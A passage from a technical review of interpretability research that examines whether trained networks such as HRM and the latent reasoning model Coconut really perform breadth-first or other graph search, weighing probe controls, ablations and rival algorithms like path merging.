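|---|---|---|
| The model's output is a valid path | 84.6, then 95.7 | 68.3, then 92.1 |
| The cell is a dead end | 96.6, then 96.6 | 97.7, then 97.1 |
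| The cell is within five steps of the start | 97.9, then 97.9 | 98.2, then 98.2 |
| The cell is within five steps of the goal | 98.0, then 98.0 | 98.0, then 98.2 |
| Distance to the start or the goal | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The results for path validity are weak when compared with the base rates. After the last segment, about 93% of the model's paths are valid, so a probe that always answered "valid" would score about 93%. The probe on the high-level state does better by less than three points, and the one on the low-level state does no better. Much of the improvement between segments also follows the base rate. After the first segment, only 24.7% of paths are valid, so always answering "invalid" would score about 75%. Validity is also a property of the output, not a search state.

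Whether a cell is a dead end depends only on the map, so the accuracy of that probe can't show whether the model fills dead ends. To test that, a probe would need to predict the round in which each cell closes. The nearness labels have a similar weakness. At most 61 of the 900 cells in a 30-by-30 grid lie within five steps of any given cell, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right for at least 93% of cells if the sample is typical.

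Probes for distance to the start and to the goal would give the most useful results for a claim about search. Rodrigues and Kang fitted both, but marked the scores as unreliable because the distances hardly varied in the evaluation data. These probes therefore neither support nor rule out a distance field.

### When removing a direction changes nothing

Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether the model uses the information that the linear probes decode. A linear probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction w in the activations, and replacing an activation vector z with z − (z · w)w removes everything that probe could decode. Removing these directions changed the model's performance little on both mazes and Sudokus, and no more than removing random directions did. By contrast, setting the whole high-level state to zero in every segment reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage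 points.

The model may still use the decoded variables, because it might store the same information in several places. Rodrigues and Kang's own results make such redundancy plausible. They trained a separate set of probes five times each and compared the directions. For walls in the high-level state, the average cosine similarity was 0.79 (1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated ones). For dead ends it was 0.02, although the probes were 83.5% accurate. Five nearly unrelated directions therefore carried much the same information, and removing one would leave the others. Multilayer probes also decoded some properties of the path from the low-level state up to 17.4 points more accurately than linear ones, and removing a single direction wouldn't necessarily affect what they decode.

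Interventions on the low-level state show that a model can use a state even when removing it has little effect. Setting this state to zero in any single segment never reduced the share of valid paths by more than 4.5 points. Replacing it with the low-level state from a different maze reduced the share by 43 to 56 points from the fifth segment onward. The model can apparently rebuild a missing state from the high-level state and the input, but a wrong state causes errors.

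A stronger removal test would train a new probe after each removal until no probe beats the base rate, then compare the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. Swapping in the variable's value from another maze is a better test still, because if the network uses the variable, the swap should produce a particular wrong answer. Redundancy can explain why a removal test might fail, but it isn't evidence that the network uses the variable, and a claim that the network runs a certain search needs that evidence.

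### A maze solved in the first two segments

HRM usually settles on its answer to a maze very early. The share of valid paths rises from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levels off near 93%. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, found that on mazes the hidden states of HRM and a smaller related model also change most sharply at the beginning. They found much of the final solution in early outputs, but treat those outputs as observations that don't establish causation.

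This leaves little to compare step by step. The average shortest path in Maze-Hard is about 114 steps long, and two segments contain only 12 updates, eight low-level and four high-level. To reach the goal in that time, a breadth-first search would have to cover nine or ten layers of the maze per update. Rodrigues and Kang recorded states after six of the 16 segments, but only two of those recordings fall in the period when most of the path forms. Two are hardly enough to establish an order of expansion, since the visited set of every search grows between them. A useful comparison would need recordings after each of the 12 updates, or within them. Recordings from later segments mostly show a finished answer, and a probe might still compute the layers of any search from that answer.

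Training compares the output of every segment with the finished path, so each intermediate output is an attempt at the answer. If an early output shows several routes, the network could be exploring them or making an uncertain guess at one path.

Averaging over many puzzles can make a sudden change look gradual. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examined HRM on difficult Sudokus. The average error fell smoothly from segment to segment, but the error on a single puzzle typically stayed level for many segments and then dropped to zero almost at once. If the drop comes at a different segment in each puzzle, the average declines smoothly. This evidence comes from Sudoku, but it is a good reason to compare a network with a search algorithm maze by maze before averaging.

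### Controls and what they rule out

A control task tests whether a probe is memorising its labels. Hewitt and Liang developed the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) for probes that label words by part of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy. In a maze study, the researcher could give each combination of cell and network step a random label that stays the same in all mazes.

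For a continuous quantity such as path distance, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) replaces the difference in accuracy with

1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task),

where the control task permutes the true values at random. The result is 0 if the probe does no better on real distances than on permuted ones, and 1 if it makes no errors.

Another control holds position fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among states from the same position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The equivalent for search is to take readings of the same cell at the same step and shuffle their "visited" labels across different mazes. The shuffled labels keep everything that position and time predict, so a probe that does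 better on the real ones must be using information about the individual maze.

Control scores can be hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, which made it look unselective, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. For instance, if a network represents each cell's identity very clearly, a probe can easily learn random labels for cells.

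A more serious limit for search is that control tasks detect probes that memorise labels but miss probes that compute them. Earle and colleagues' hand-coded network runs breadth-first search with a small set of fixed local rules. A probe of that design would label every new maze correctly but couldn't memorise random labels, so its selectivity would be high even though it did the whole search itself. Researchers can detect this by training the same probe on the raw maze, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board. If the probe does equally well there, the match between the decoded state and a search algorithm is no evidence that the network searches.

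A probe may also do better on activations than on the raw maze just because the network mixes its inputs non-linearly. Training the probe on an untrained network of the same design tests for this. If the probe scores equally well on both networks, training didn't create the decoded feature, but the network may still compute it. For example, in the hidden layer of Hoover and colleagues' maze solver, a front spreads from the goal for any positive value of the learned number m, so an untrained version would spread the front layer by layer in the same way.

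To remove the effect of geometry, the researcher can first predict each label from the cell's coordinates, the network step and the Manhattan distances to the start and goal, then test how much the probe improves on that prediction. In the 24-cell maze, the Manhattan distance from the start alone accounts for 78% of the variance in path distance from the start. This correction suits tests for path distance but is too severe for A*'s heuristic h, which is itself a Manhattan distance and is therefore removed completely.

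If the probe still works on an unseen family of mazes, such as mazes with loops after training on mazes without them, it isn't relying on a memorised map or on regularities of one maze generator, but it could still have learned to search. The test also requires the network to work on the new family, and a simpler puzzle isn't always easier for it. Ren and Liu found that HRM could solve very hard Sudokus but fail on one with a single blank cell.

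A decoder with no fitted parameters can't learn to search. Sakib and colleagues describe a goal g by a list φ(g) of its distances from landmark cells a₁, a₂ and so on, and recover its distance from a cell s as

d̂(s, g) = minimum over i of [d(aᵢ, s) + φᵢ(g)].

Each term is the length of a route from s to g through one landmark, so if the distances are exact, the result is correct whenever some landmark lies on a shortest path. Replacing the list with random numbers gave a rank correlation of 0.004 between decoded and true distances. But the decoder requires the researcher to know the format in advance, and it would miss distances that a network stored in another form.

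An analysis needs a baseline for position even when it has no fitted parameters. Sakib and colleagues checked whether agents that could attend to individual landmarks used this formula to find shortest paths. In two training runs, the landmark nearest the goal, a choice that doesn't depend on the agent's position, received 2.52 and 1.85 times as much attention as chance would predict. The landmark that the formula selects received 1.59 and 1.43 times as much as chance, which would have looked like support for the formula without this comparison. The agents were attending to the area around the goal, not computing shortest paths through the landmarks.

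## Breadth-first search in latent reasoning models: the claim and the controls

Several research groups have applied such controls to the claim that Coconut, a latent reasoning model, performs breadth-first search in its hidden vectors. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the model and the claim.

### Coconut and ProsQA

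Coconut feeds a hidden vector back as its next input, and Hao and colleagues call each such vector a continuous thought. They started from a pretrained GPT-2 and first trained it to write out its reasoning before each answer. They then trained it in stages. At stage k, they replaced the first k written steps with k thoughts, and the model had to write the rest. After six stages it produced six thoughts and then the answer. The training loss covered only the remaining text, so it didn't specify what a thought should contain.

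The task, ProsQA, is a graph problem written in words. Each problem consists of statements, such as "Tom is a terpus" and "Every terpus is a brimpus", and a question, such as "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" Each statement is a one-way link, and a path leads from the start (here Tom) to exactly one of the two candidates. The average problem has 23 nodes, 36 links and a shortest path of 3.8 links. Coconut answered 97.0% of the test problems correctly. GPT-2 scored 77.5% when trained to write its steps and 76.7% when trained to answer directly.

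### The original reading

To see what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues stopped the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability it gave each concept of coming next. In their main example, the starting node has four children. After the first thought, the most probable child was "lempus", at 0.33. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", a child of "grimpus", which is another of the four. They concluded that the model had kept several branches open. Across the test set, probability was spread over several nodes after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. Hao and colleagues compared this to breadth-first search and described the probabilities as an implicit value function, an estimate of how likely each node is to lead to the target.

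The comparison to breadth-first search is loose even if the measurements are right. Breadth-first search has no value function and expands nodes whether or not they lead to the target. A search that follows several branches and drops the weak ones is closer to beam search, which keeps a limited number of the best-ranked nodes at each depth.

The measurement also can't distinguish a model that has four nodes in its frontier from one that is unsure which of four nodes comes next. Probabilities for the next concept add up to at most 1, so both models can produce the same numbers. The second possibility is likely because the model was trained in stages to write step k + 1 after k thoughts. Any model that has learned this will name children after few thoughts and deeper nodes after more.

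### A whole frontier in one vector

A theoretical result makes the claim plausible. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can use D continuous thoughts to decide which candidate is reachable, where D is the diameter of the graph, the longest distance between any two nodes. The best known method for fixed-depth transformers that write their steps as words needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

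The proof relies on the fact that one vector can store a set. Suppose each node v has a vector u(v) of length 1, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other. A set S of n nodes can then have the vector

s = (1/√n) × (sum of u(v) over all v in S).

The dot product of s with u(w) is 1/√n if w is in S and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe could recover the set exactly. In the construction, each thought is such a superposition. It holds several search frontiers at once, and the network extends all branches together. A model that writes its steps has to choose a branch, because a written word can name only one node.

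Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with continuous thoughts. It did better on reachability than a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps, and its thoughts encoded several frontier nodes even though the training data showed only the best path. In *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), the same researchers analysed how this arises in a simplified model. They found that the model's preference for following links from its current nodes stays bounded during training, which keeps the model from committing fully to one branch.

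These results show that suitable weights exist and that training can find something like them in a small model. Coconut's version of GPT-2 may not have such weights, since a pretrained network with 12 layers can answer in other ways.

### The same pattern without recurrence

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the original measurement on Coconut and several controls, all based on GPT-2. One control kept Coconut's stages but replaced the thoughts with learned pause tokens, fixed inputs that give the model extra positions to compute in, so no vector passes from one pause to the next. A second control kept the recurrence but disturbed the curriculum by drawing training examples from other stages with probability 0.3. The other controls were CODI, a latent reasoning model that learns from a version of itself that writes its steps, GPT-2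 without task training, and GPT-2 trained to write its reasoning.

Coconut reproduced the published pattern. With more thoughts, the probability of nodes that lead to the target rose and the spread over nodes fell. The pause model showed the same pattern, although it has no recurrence that could carry a frontier from one step to the next. In the model with the disturbed curriculum, the pattern reversed, and probabilities were high at shallow depth and declined at greater depth. The pattern therefore followed the curriculum rather than the recurrence, as one would expect if it reflects which step the model has learned to write next.

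The pause model could still be searching, because its 12 layers process the whole problem and each layer could advance a search by one or more links. The control shows only that we can't infer from the pattern that a search runs through the thoughts.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts at test time. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ProsQA and on grade-school arithmetic problems.

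| Model | ProsQA | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, disturbed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Removing Coconut's thoughts lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points on the graph task, where researchers had decoded a search from them, but eliminated most of its accuracy on arithmetic. The arithmetic result shows that removing thoughts can lower accuracy when a model depends on them.

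A model might use its thoughts when it has them and solve the problem another way when it doesn't. To check this, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a problem and on a partner problem with a different answer, then copied activations from the first run into the second. On ProsQA, activations from the prompt moved the output towards the first problem's answer, and activations from the thoughts had almost no effect. The thoughts also hardly changed from step to step. Using the previous thought as the prediction for the next one worked about as well as any fitted rule. The frontier of a breadth-first search, however, has to change at every layer of the graph.

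The thoughts did have some effect on the answers. When Aswal and colleagues strongly amplified the directions in a thought to which the loss was most sensitive, Coconut's answers flipped more often than when they amplified random directions. They conclude that a model's use of its thoughts is a matter of degree. But the search claim requires ordinary thoughts to carry the frontier, and an effect that appears only under strong amplification is weak evidence of this.

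### Answers that need no thoughts

Hao and colleagues' own results had already suggested this. A model with Coconut's curriculum but pause tokens instead of continuous thoughts scored 96.6% on ProsQA, and one with the curriculum and no extra positions scored 95.5%. A model with continuous thoughts but no curriculum scored 76.1%, no better than direct answers. The gain of about 20 points came almost entirely from the curriculum.

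Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, confirmed this with two further tests. They ended the latent phase early and recorded when the answer stopped changing. On ProsQA, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any latent step, while models that wrote their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps across the tasks tested. They also trained individual models to answer in three modes (directly, after written steps, or after latent thoughts), so that all three modes had the same training data. For Coconut, direct answers and answers after latent thoughts were equally accurate on ProsQA, both with GPT-2 and a Llama model of about a billion parameters. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the models might still search while they process the prompt.

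In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the thoughts instead of removing them. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in each of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, which made it more than 100 times as long as a typical thought. Accuracy on ProsQA barely changed for three of the four methods they tested, including Coconut. The fourth, CoLaR, trains its latent vectors to match compressed pieces of written reasoning. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level, without latent steps. ProsQA therefore allows a shortcut without forcing every model to use it.

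Cui and colleagues also examined the search interpretation directly. They found that one thought can encode several candidates for the next step, but the model suppresses some before exploring them sufficiently. This is hard to reconcile with breadth-first search, which must keep every branch until it has expanded it.

### Training from scratch

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch. Removing the thoughts lowered the fine-tuned models' ProsQA scores by at most 1.0 point, across GPT-2 and three other pretrained models. They also passed each thought directly through the model's output layer to see which concepts scored highest. In Coconut based on GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the first step. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next node dominated the early steps,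 and the answer dominated only at the end.

This result differs from the spread of probability that Hao and colleagues found, probably because the readouts differ. Making the model continue in words prompts it to write the next step, as it was trained to do, while applying the output layer to a thought does not. Two reasonable readouts of the same kind of model can therefore suggest different things, one a search and the other a finished answer.

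In the small models trained from scratch, by contrast, the thoughts favoured the correct next node but left substantial probability on its neighbours, and the distribution moved along the path from step to step. Removing the thoughts reduced a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%, and a 12-layer model's from 91.2% to 34.1%. These drops show that the thoughts mattered, and models of this type may well search.

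But 13.8% is far below the 50% expected from a random choice between the two candidates, so the model must often have named neither. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained these models with a different curriculum, in which the model learns to name the i-th node on the path after i thoughts. The number of thoughts therefore indicates which node to name, and a model with no thoughts may name a node near the start. Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from this change in curriculum and not from a missing search.

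The fine-tuned and new models also differ in more than pretraining. The new models used a simplified version of ProsQA, a vocabulary of 40 symbols and the different curriculum. Pretraining may cause the shortcut, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues offer some evidence for how. When they fed an equal mixture of words into Pythia, a pretrained model, the last layers settled on few words, which didn't happen with random weights. Training GPT-2 with and without its pretrained weights on the same problems, vocabulary and curriculum would isolate the effect of pretraining.

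Width also mattered, as models with vectors of 64 or fewer numbers never exceeded 68.3%, even with 12 layers. This partly fits the theory, because 40 symbols need at least 40 dimensions for their vectors to all be at right angles to each other, and Zhu and colleagues' construction reserves three blocks of that size.

### Five variants of one transformer

Cheng and Zhang avoided the differences between pretrained and new models by training every variant from random weights on the same 400,000 problems. All five variants had four layers and vectors of 256 numbers:

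- The direct variant answers immediately.
- The chain-of-thought variant writes the shortest proof first.
- The pause variant has six pause tokens before the answer.
- The full-latent variant has six continuous thoughts and can still read the prompt when it answers, as Coconut can.
- The bottleneck-latent variant also has six thoughts, but it can read only those six vectors when it answers.

The bottleneck removes the weakness that undermined the reading of Coconut. If the answer depends only on the thoughts, they must contain whatever the model has computed, though that isn't necessarily a search. Both latent variants learned the task without written steps or a curriculum, whereas Hao and colleagues' model had failed to. The larger training set or the new weights may explain the difference.

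On new problems with three to six links, the latent variants were almost perfect and the pause variant did nearly as well. On problems with seven to twelve links, the bottleneck variant did slightly better than the full-latent one, and both clearly beat the others.

Cheng and Zhang compared the activations of each variant with the frontiers of a forward search, using the similarity matrix and diagonality score described earlier. The bottleneck variant had the highest and most consistent scores across problem lengths, followed by the full-latent variant. The direct and pause variants showed almost no progression. The chain-of-thought variant showed some, which isn't surprising for a model trained to write the path in order, but it generalised worst. So a model's activations can match the order of a forward search even if the model can't search reliably.

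### Shortcuts in the number of links

In the test described earlier, Cheng and Zhang reversed which candidate had more incoming links. This greatly changed the accuracy of the direct and pause variants, but affected the latent variants much less and chain-of-thought hardly at all.

A second test changed the links at the two nodes that follow the start. This time the change hurt chain-of-thought and barely affected the other variants. Chain-of-thought tended to choose the node with fewer incoming links relative to outgoing ones, both for its first written step and, in effect, for its answer. Testing only the first cue would have made chain-of-thought look free of shortcuts.

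These results complicate the comparison between short and long problems. The long graphs come from a different generator, which creates two separate paths of equal length, one to each candidate, and adds links only into nodes off those paths. Each candidate therefore has exactly one incoming link, which removes the cue that the direct and pause variants had learned. Their drop in accuracy may come partly from the missing cue and partly from the greater depth.

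### Changing a link at one depth

The strongest evidence for a forward search comes from the pairs of problems described earlier. In each pair, swapping the destinations of two links, one on the chain to each candidate, reverses the correct answer. Cheng and Zhang varied the depth d of the swapped links. They ran the model on both versions, copied the thought at step t from the changed version into the original run, let the model compute the remaining thoughts, and checked whether the model's answer changed.

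If the thoughts carry a search forward from the start, an exchange near the start should affect early thoughts, and an exchange far from it should affect only later ones. Backward chaining predicts the opposite order. The results followed the forward prediction in the bottleneck variant, but the pattern was less clear in the full-latent variant and absent in the pause variant. Coconut resembles the full-latent variant, so the best evidence for search comes from the bottleneck variant, whose design differs from Coconut's.

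The bottleneck variant solved 12-link problems with six thoughts, and its accuracy held up with five or seven, so it did not advance exactly one link per thought. Cheng and Zhang call this a "soft" forward search.

They also looked for the parts of the network responsible. Of the 20 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, they kept eight and replaced the output of the others with average values. The reduced network chose the same candidate as the full one in 90.9% of new long problems. With eight random parts instead, the figure was 55.8%. In one attention head in the last layer, changes to A in a statement "A is B" affected the answer mainly through the keys, which determine where attention goes. Changes to B affected it mainly through the values, which determine what information is retrieved. The head looks up a link by its source and retrieves its destination, which is a forward step.

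### Whether the backward comparison could have succeeded

Cheng and Zhang ran the same similarity analysis for backward tracing from both candidates at once and found no consistent progression in any variant. How strongly this result counts against backward tracing depends on the graphs.

In the long graphs, every node on the two paths has one incoming link at most. Going back from the candidates, a search therefore finds exactly two nodes at every depth, one on each path. The similarity analysis looks for pairs of problems whose states resemble each other, and with random labels two sets of two nodes usually have nothing in common. Each long graph has 28 nodes, so there are at least 28 labels. Even with only 28, two such sets share a node in just 14% of cases:

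1 − (26 × 25) / (28 × 27) = 0.14.

With more labels the share is smaller. Most of the differences the analysis tries to explain are then identical.

Small sets alone don't explain the failure, though. On 12-link problems, the forward frontier contains the next node on the path and at most two others, because the generator adds only two nodes off the paths, but the forward comparison still showed a progression. The backward comparison also showed no consistent progression on problems with three to six links, which come from the original kind of graph, where nodes can have several incoming links.

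Two other features of the test could have hidden backward tracing. The reference state always includes both candidates, but a model only needs to trace one, since the other must be correct if that trace doesn't reach the start. More importantly, the analysis covered the prompt's last position and the thoughts, but not the positions of the two candidates. The candidates come after the list of statements, so the model could trace some links backward at those positions before the first thought. Running the same analysis on a network built to trace backward would show which of these cases the test can detect. Without such a control, the exchanged links are better evidence against backward chaining than the similarity scores.

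### Searches that the study did not test

For the bottleneck variant, the interventions make it unlikely that the model bases its answer on the number of links at a candidate, that the thoughts merely repeat a finished answer, or that the thoughts carry backward chaining. They do not show which kind of forward search the model runs.

A goal-directed search would follow the path to the correct candidate and ignore most side branches. On the 12-link problems, the breadth-first frontier has at most three nodes, and the goal-directed search's state would contain one of them, so it would produce a similar progression. It would also pass the test with exchanged links, because those links lie on the two main chains. The model could learn to estimate distance from the links around a node or from what it computes at the candidates' positions, even though random labels don't indicate distance.

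The nodes off the path distinguish the two algorithms, because breadth-first search must expand those that are closer to the start than the goal is, while a search with a perfect estimate expands none of them. Problems with seven links suit this test best, since the generator places six such nodes beside each path. A researcher could swap two links within the side branches, which leaves the answer unchanged, and check whether the thoughts change at the corresponding depth, as they should if the model runs breadth-first search.

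Bidirectional search also remains possible, and one of Cheng and Zhang's experiments gives a reason to consider it. When they replaced the keys at the candidates' positions with keys from a graph in which the two chains led to the opposite candidates, the model's preference for the correct answer fell. It recovered when they also replaced the queries from the thoughts with those from a run that started from the other chain. The answer therefore depends on a match between the thoughts and information about the graph stored at each candidate. Cheng and Zhang interpret this as matching candidates against a forward search. The stored information could also be a set of nodes from which the candidate is reachable, in which case the thoughts would only have to reach that set. This would help explain how six thoughts can cover 12 links, but so would joining pieces of path in parallel, and Cheng and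 Zhang tested neither.

A researcher could separate these explanations by training a probe at each candidate's position to recover its ancestors, and training the same probe on an untrained network as a control. If the probe recovers the ancestors two or three links back, replacing them with the other candidate's ancestors should change the answer even when the thoughts stay the same.

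## Algorithms that were not among the candidates

Cheng and Zhang compared their models with forward and backward search but not with bidirectional search. If the algorithm a model uses is not among the candidates, one of the candidates will still fit best, and the evidence for it can look strong.

Suppose a network solves the 24-cell maze by flooding from both S and G until the floods meet at P4, as the Sokoban network plans from both ends. It has then visited 20 cells: the nine path cells, T1 to T4, A1 to A4 and all three B cells. A researcher decodes this set without error and compares it with the sets visited by the four algorithms from the recovery test, again assuming that A* and greedy search skip A2. The table counts the cells where each algorithm's set differs from the decoded one.

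| Cells | Breadth-first | A* | Greedy | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path (9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T branch (7) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A branch (5) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B branch (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total (24) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Of the four algorithms, breadth-first search fits best. If the researcher assumes that the probe misreads 10% of cells, the odds are 9 to 1 in its favour over A* or backward chaining. Ten mazes with the same margin would raise the odds to about 3.5 billion to 1, so more data would strengthen the wrong conclusion. The recovery test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it simulates only the algorithms on the list, but the number of errors would. A probe with that error rate gets seven or more of 24 cells wrong only about 0.7% of the time if its errors are independent, so none of the four algorithms is a plausible source of this set.

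### Backward chaining in trees

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that a textbook algorithm fits well, though the algorithm is only part of what the network does. The network is a six-layer transformer trained on directed binary trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the edges, then gives a leaf as the goal and the root as the start, and the model outputs the path from root to goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

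The model has one attention head per layer. In the first layer, the head copies the source of each edge to the position of that edge's target, and copies the goal to the last position of the input. In each later layer, the head at the last position retrieves the source of the edge that leads into the most recently reached node, starting with the goal. Each step moves one level up the tree, so the five remaining layers can climb five edges from the goal.

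If this account is right, the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, and nothing else about the tree should affect its output. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing the head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. For paths of up to five edges, the model performed nearly as well as before. This is stronger evidence than decoding a visited set, because the hypothesis also predicts which changes should make no difference.

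On longer paths, the account still held for the first four layers, but the same replacement in the last two made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Brinkmann and colleagues found two further mechanisms there. One uses "register tokens", input positions such as commas whose content the model no longer needs. At several of these positions, the model climbs from some other node, then joins these pieces to the path it has traced from the goal. When the researchers overwrote the register tokens after layer four, performance was unaffected on paths of up to four edges but fell on longer ones, especially those beyond five edges.

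The register tokens come before the goal in the input, and each position in this transformer can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the information stored at the register tokens can't depend on the goal. Backward chaining starts at the goal, so it doesn't describe this part of the computation. A researcher who decoded only the last position would miss this part.

The other mechanism is a guess in which the model favours children of the current node that aren't leaves. This often works because long paths leave few nodes for side branches. A path of ten edges uses 11 of the 16 nodes, so only five are left for wrong turns.

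### What trees can and can't reveal

Backward chaining follows a single path up a directed tree, so experiments on trees show little about how it works beyond its direction. It never has to choose between nodes, so its breadth-first and depth-first versions are identical, and it never needs a visited set. In other graphs, a node can have two incoming edges, and a head that retrieves one source would have to pick one or somehow hold both. Experiments on trees can't show which it does.

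An earlier project with some of the same researchers gives a reason to expect a difference. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) trained one transformer on trees and another on strongly connected graphs, in which every node can reach every other. Both had attention heads that appeared to copy the goal and step back from it. In the second model, the position of an edge B→C also attended to both A→B and C→D, so a piece of path might grow at both ends. The tree model lacked the attention from B→C to C→D. This evidence comes mostly from attention patterns. The type of graph may also not be the only cause of the difference, because the second model had four heads per layer and the tree model had one.

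The order of the edge list also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues found that edge positions in the tree model trace paths backward through edges listed earlier. This can't happen if the list runs from the leaves up to the root, because the edge above any given edge always comes later. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on shuffled lists but analysed only lists in leaf-to-root order, so their main results could not show this mechanism. They expected other orders to bring minor variations.

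### Path merging

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) propose an algorithm in which the start node has no special role during most of the computation. They trained six-layer transformers on directed graphs without cycles, with up to 41 nodes. Given a start node and a goal node, the model outputs the next node on a path between them.

In path merging, every node stores the set of nodes it can reach. Let R_k(v) be the set that v can reach in at most k steps, including v itself. The first network layer gives each node the targets of its own edges, which produces R_1(v). In every later layer, each node reads the sets of the nodes already in its own set and adds them:

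R_2k(v) = union of R_k(u) over all u in R_k(v).

This doubles the reach, because any route of at most 2k steps has a middle node at most k steps from each end. After network layer ℓ, each set therefore extends 2^(ℓ−1) steps. The next table shows this for two nodes on the chain 1→2→…→9, with node 1 as the start.

| After network layer | Set of node 1 | Set of node 5 | Breadth-first search from node 1 has the same set as node 1 after |
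|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 1 step |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 5 to 7 | 2 steps |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 5 to 9 | 4 steps |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 8 steps |

A researcher who decodes only the start's set and allows any non-decreasing alignment will find a perfect match with breadth-first search. Until the search reaches the goal, this holds on every graph, not only on chains, because the start's set R_k contains exactly the nodes at distance k or less, and so does the visited set of breadth-first search after layer k. Requiring one search layer per network layer would end the match, but, as with the hand-built networks, it could also reject a network that does run breadth-first search.

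The researcher can distinguish path merging from breadth-first search and backward chaining by decoding the set for a node u that the start can't reach and that can't reach the goal. Neither breadth-first search from the start nor backward chaining visits u, but path merging builds a set for u just as it does for the start. The researcher can train a probe to predict R_4(u) after the third network layer. Because the graph alone determines R_4(u), the researcher can compare this probe with the same probe trained on the raw input and on an untrained network. If the network merges paths, changing the start and goal should leave u's set unchanged.

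A stored table of distances between all pairs of nodes would pass this test too, so the researcher also has to check that the sets grow from layer to layer. An intervention would provide further evidence. On the chain, deleting node 9 from node 5's set after the third layer should remove it from node 1's set after the fourth.

Saparov and colleagues looked for the algorithm by altering attention weights one at a time, keeping the operations that affected the prediction, and then changing parts of the input to find what each operation depended on. They assumed no algorithm in this reconstruction, but they did in the final count, where they treated an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the path into the last position. The method explained 92% to 99% of examples, depending on the type of problem, for the model trained on graphs designed to prevent shortcuts,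 and at most 5% for an untrained model.

Another of their results suggests that the criterion is too lenient. A model trained on ordinary random graphs answered only 26% of problems correctly when it had to search five steps ahead, yet the method found path merging in 88% of such problems. An algorithm that finds the goal can't by itself account for so many wrong answers. The merges may be present in these cases without determining the output.

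The merges are also imperfect, and in the model trained on the designed graphs, only 69% to 86% of them combined the largest sets available. Perfect doubling was unnecessary because it would reach 32 steps in six layers, and the model's longest problems required 20. Because of these imperfect merges, the set for the start vertex in the trained network may have gaps that breadth-first search would never leave, and a researcher could easily mistake them for probe error.

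Even the rate of growth may depend on how the input is written. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) derives that a three-layer transformer can always follow three steps, but can follow four only if the facts are in a suitable order. A trained model got 46.1% of four-step problems right. The alignment that fits one listing of a graph may therefore fail on another listing of the same graph, even though breadth-first search has the same layers for both.

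### Shortest paths from approximate distances

A network may also find short paths without expanding nodes. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write a shortest path between two nodes of an undirected graph with at most ten nodes. They found no evidence of methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm. Instead, the first layer appears to give every edge coordinates that place neighbouring edges close together. Heads in the second layer then attend to the edges at the current node and at the target.

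The coordinates resemble those of spectral graph theory, which describes a graph through the eigenvectors of a matrix. Cohen and colleagues use the line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their edges share an endpoint. Its matrix has 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each linked pair of nodes i and j, and 0 elsewhere, where dᵢ is the number of links at node i. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change gradually across the graph, so their entries can serve as coordinates. In a corridor of five cells, the first of these eigenvectors gives the four edges the values 1, 0.71, −0.71 and −1, in order along the corridor.

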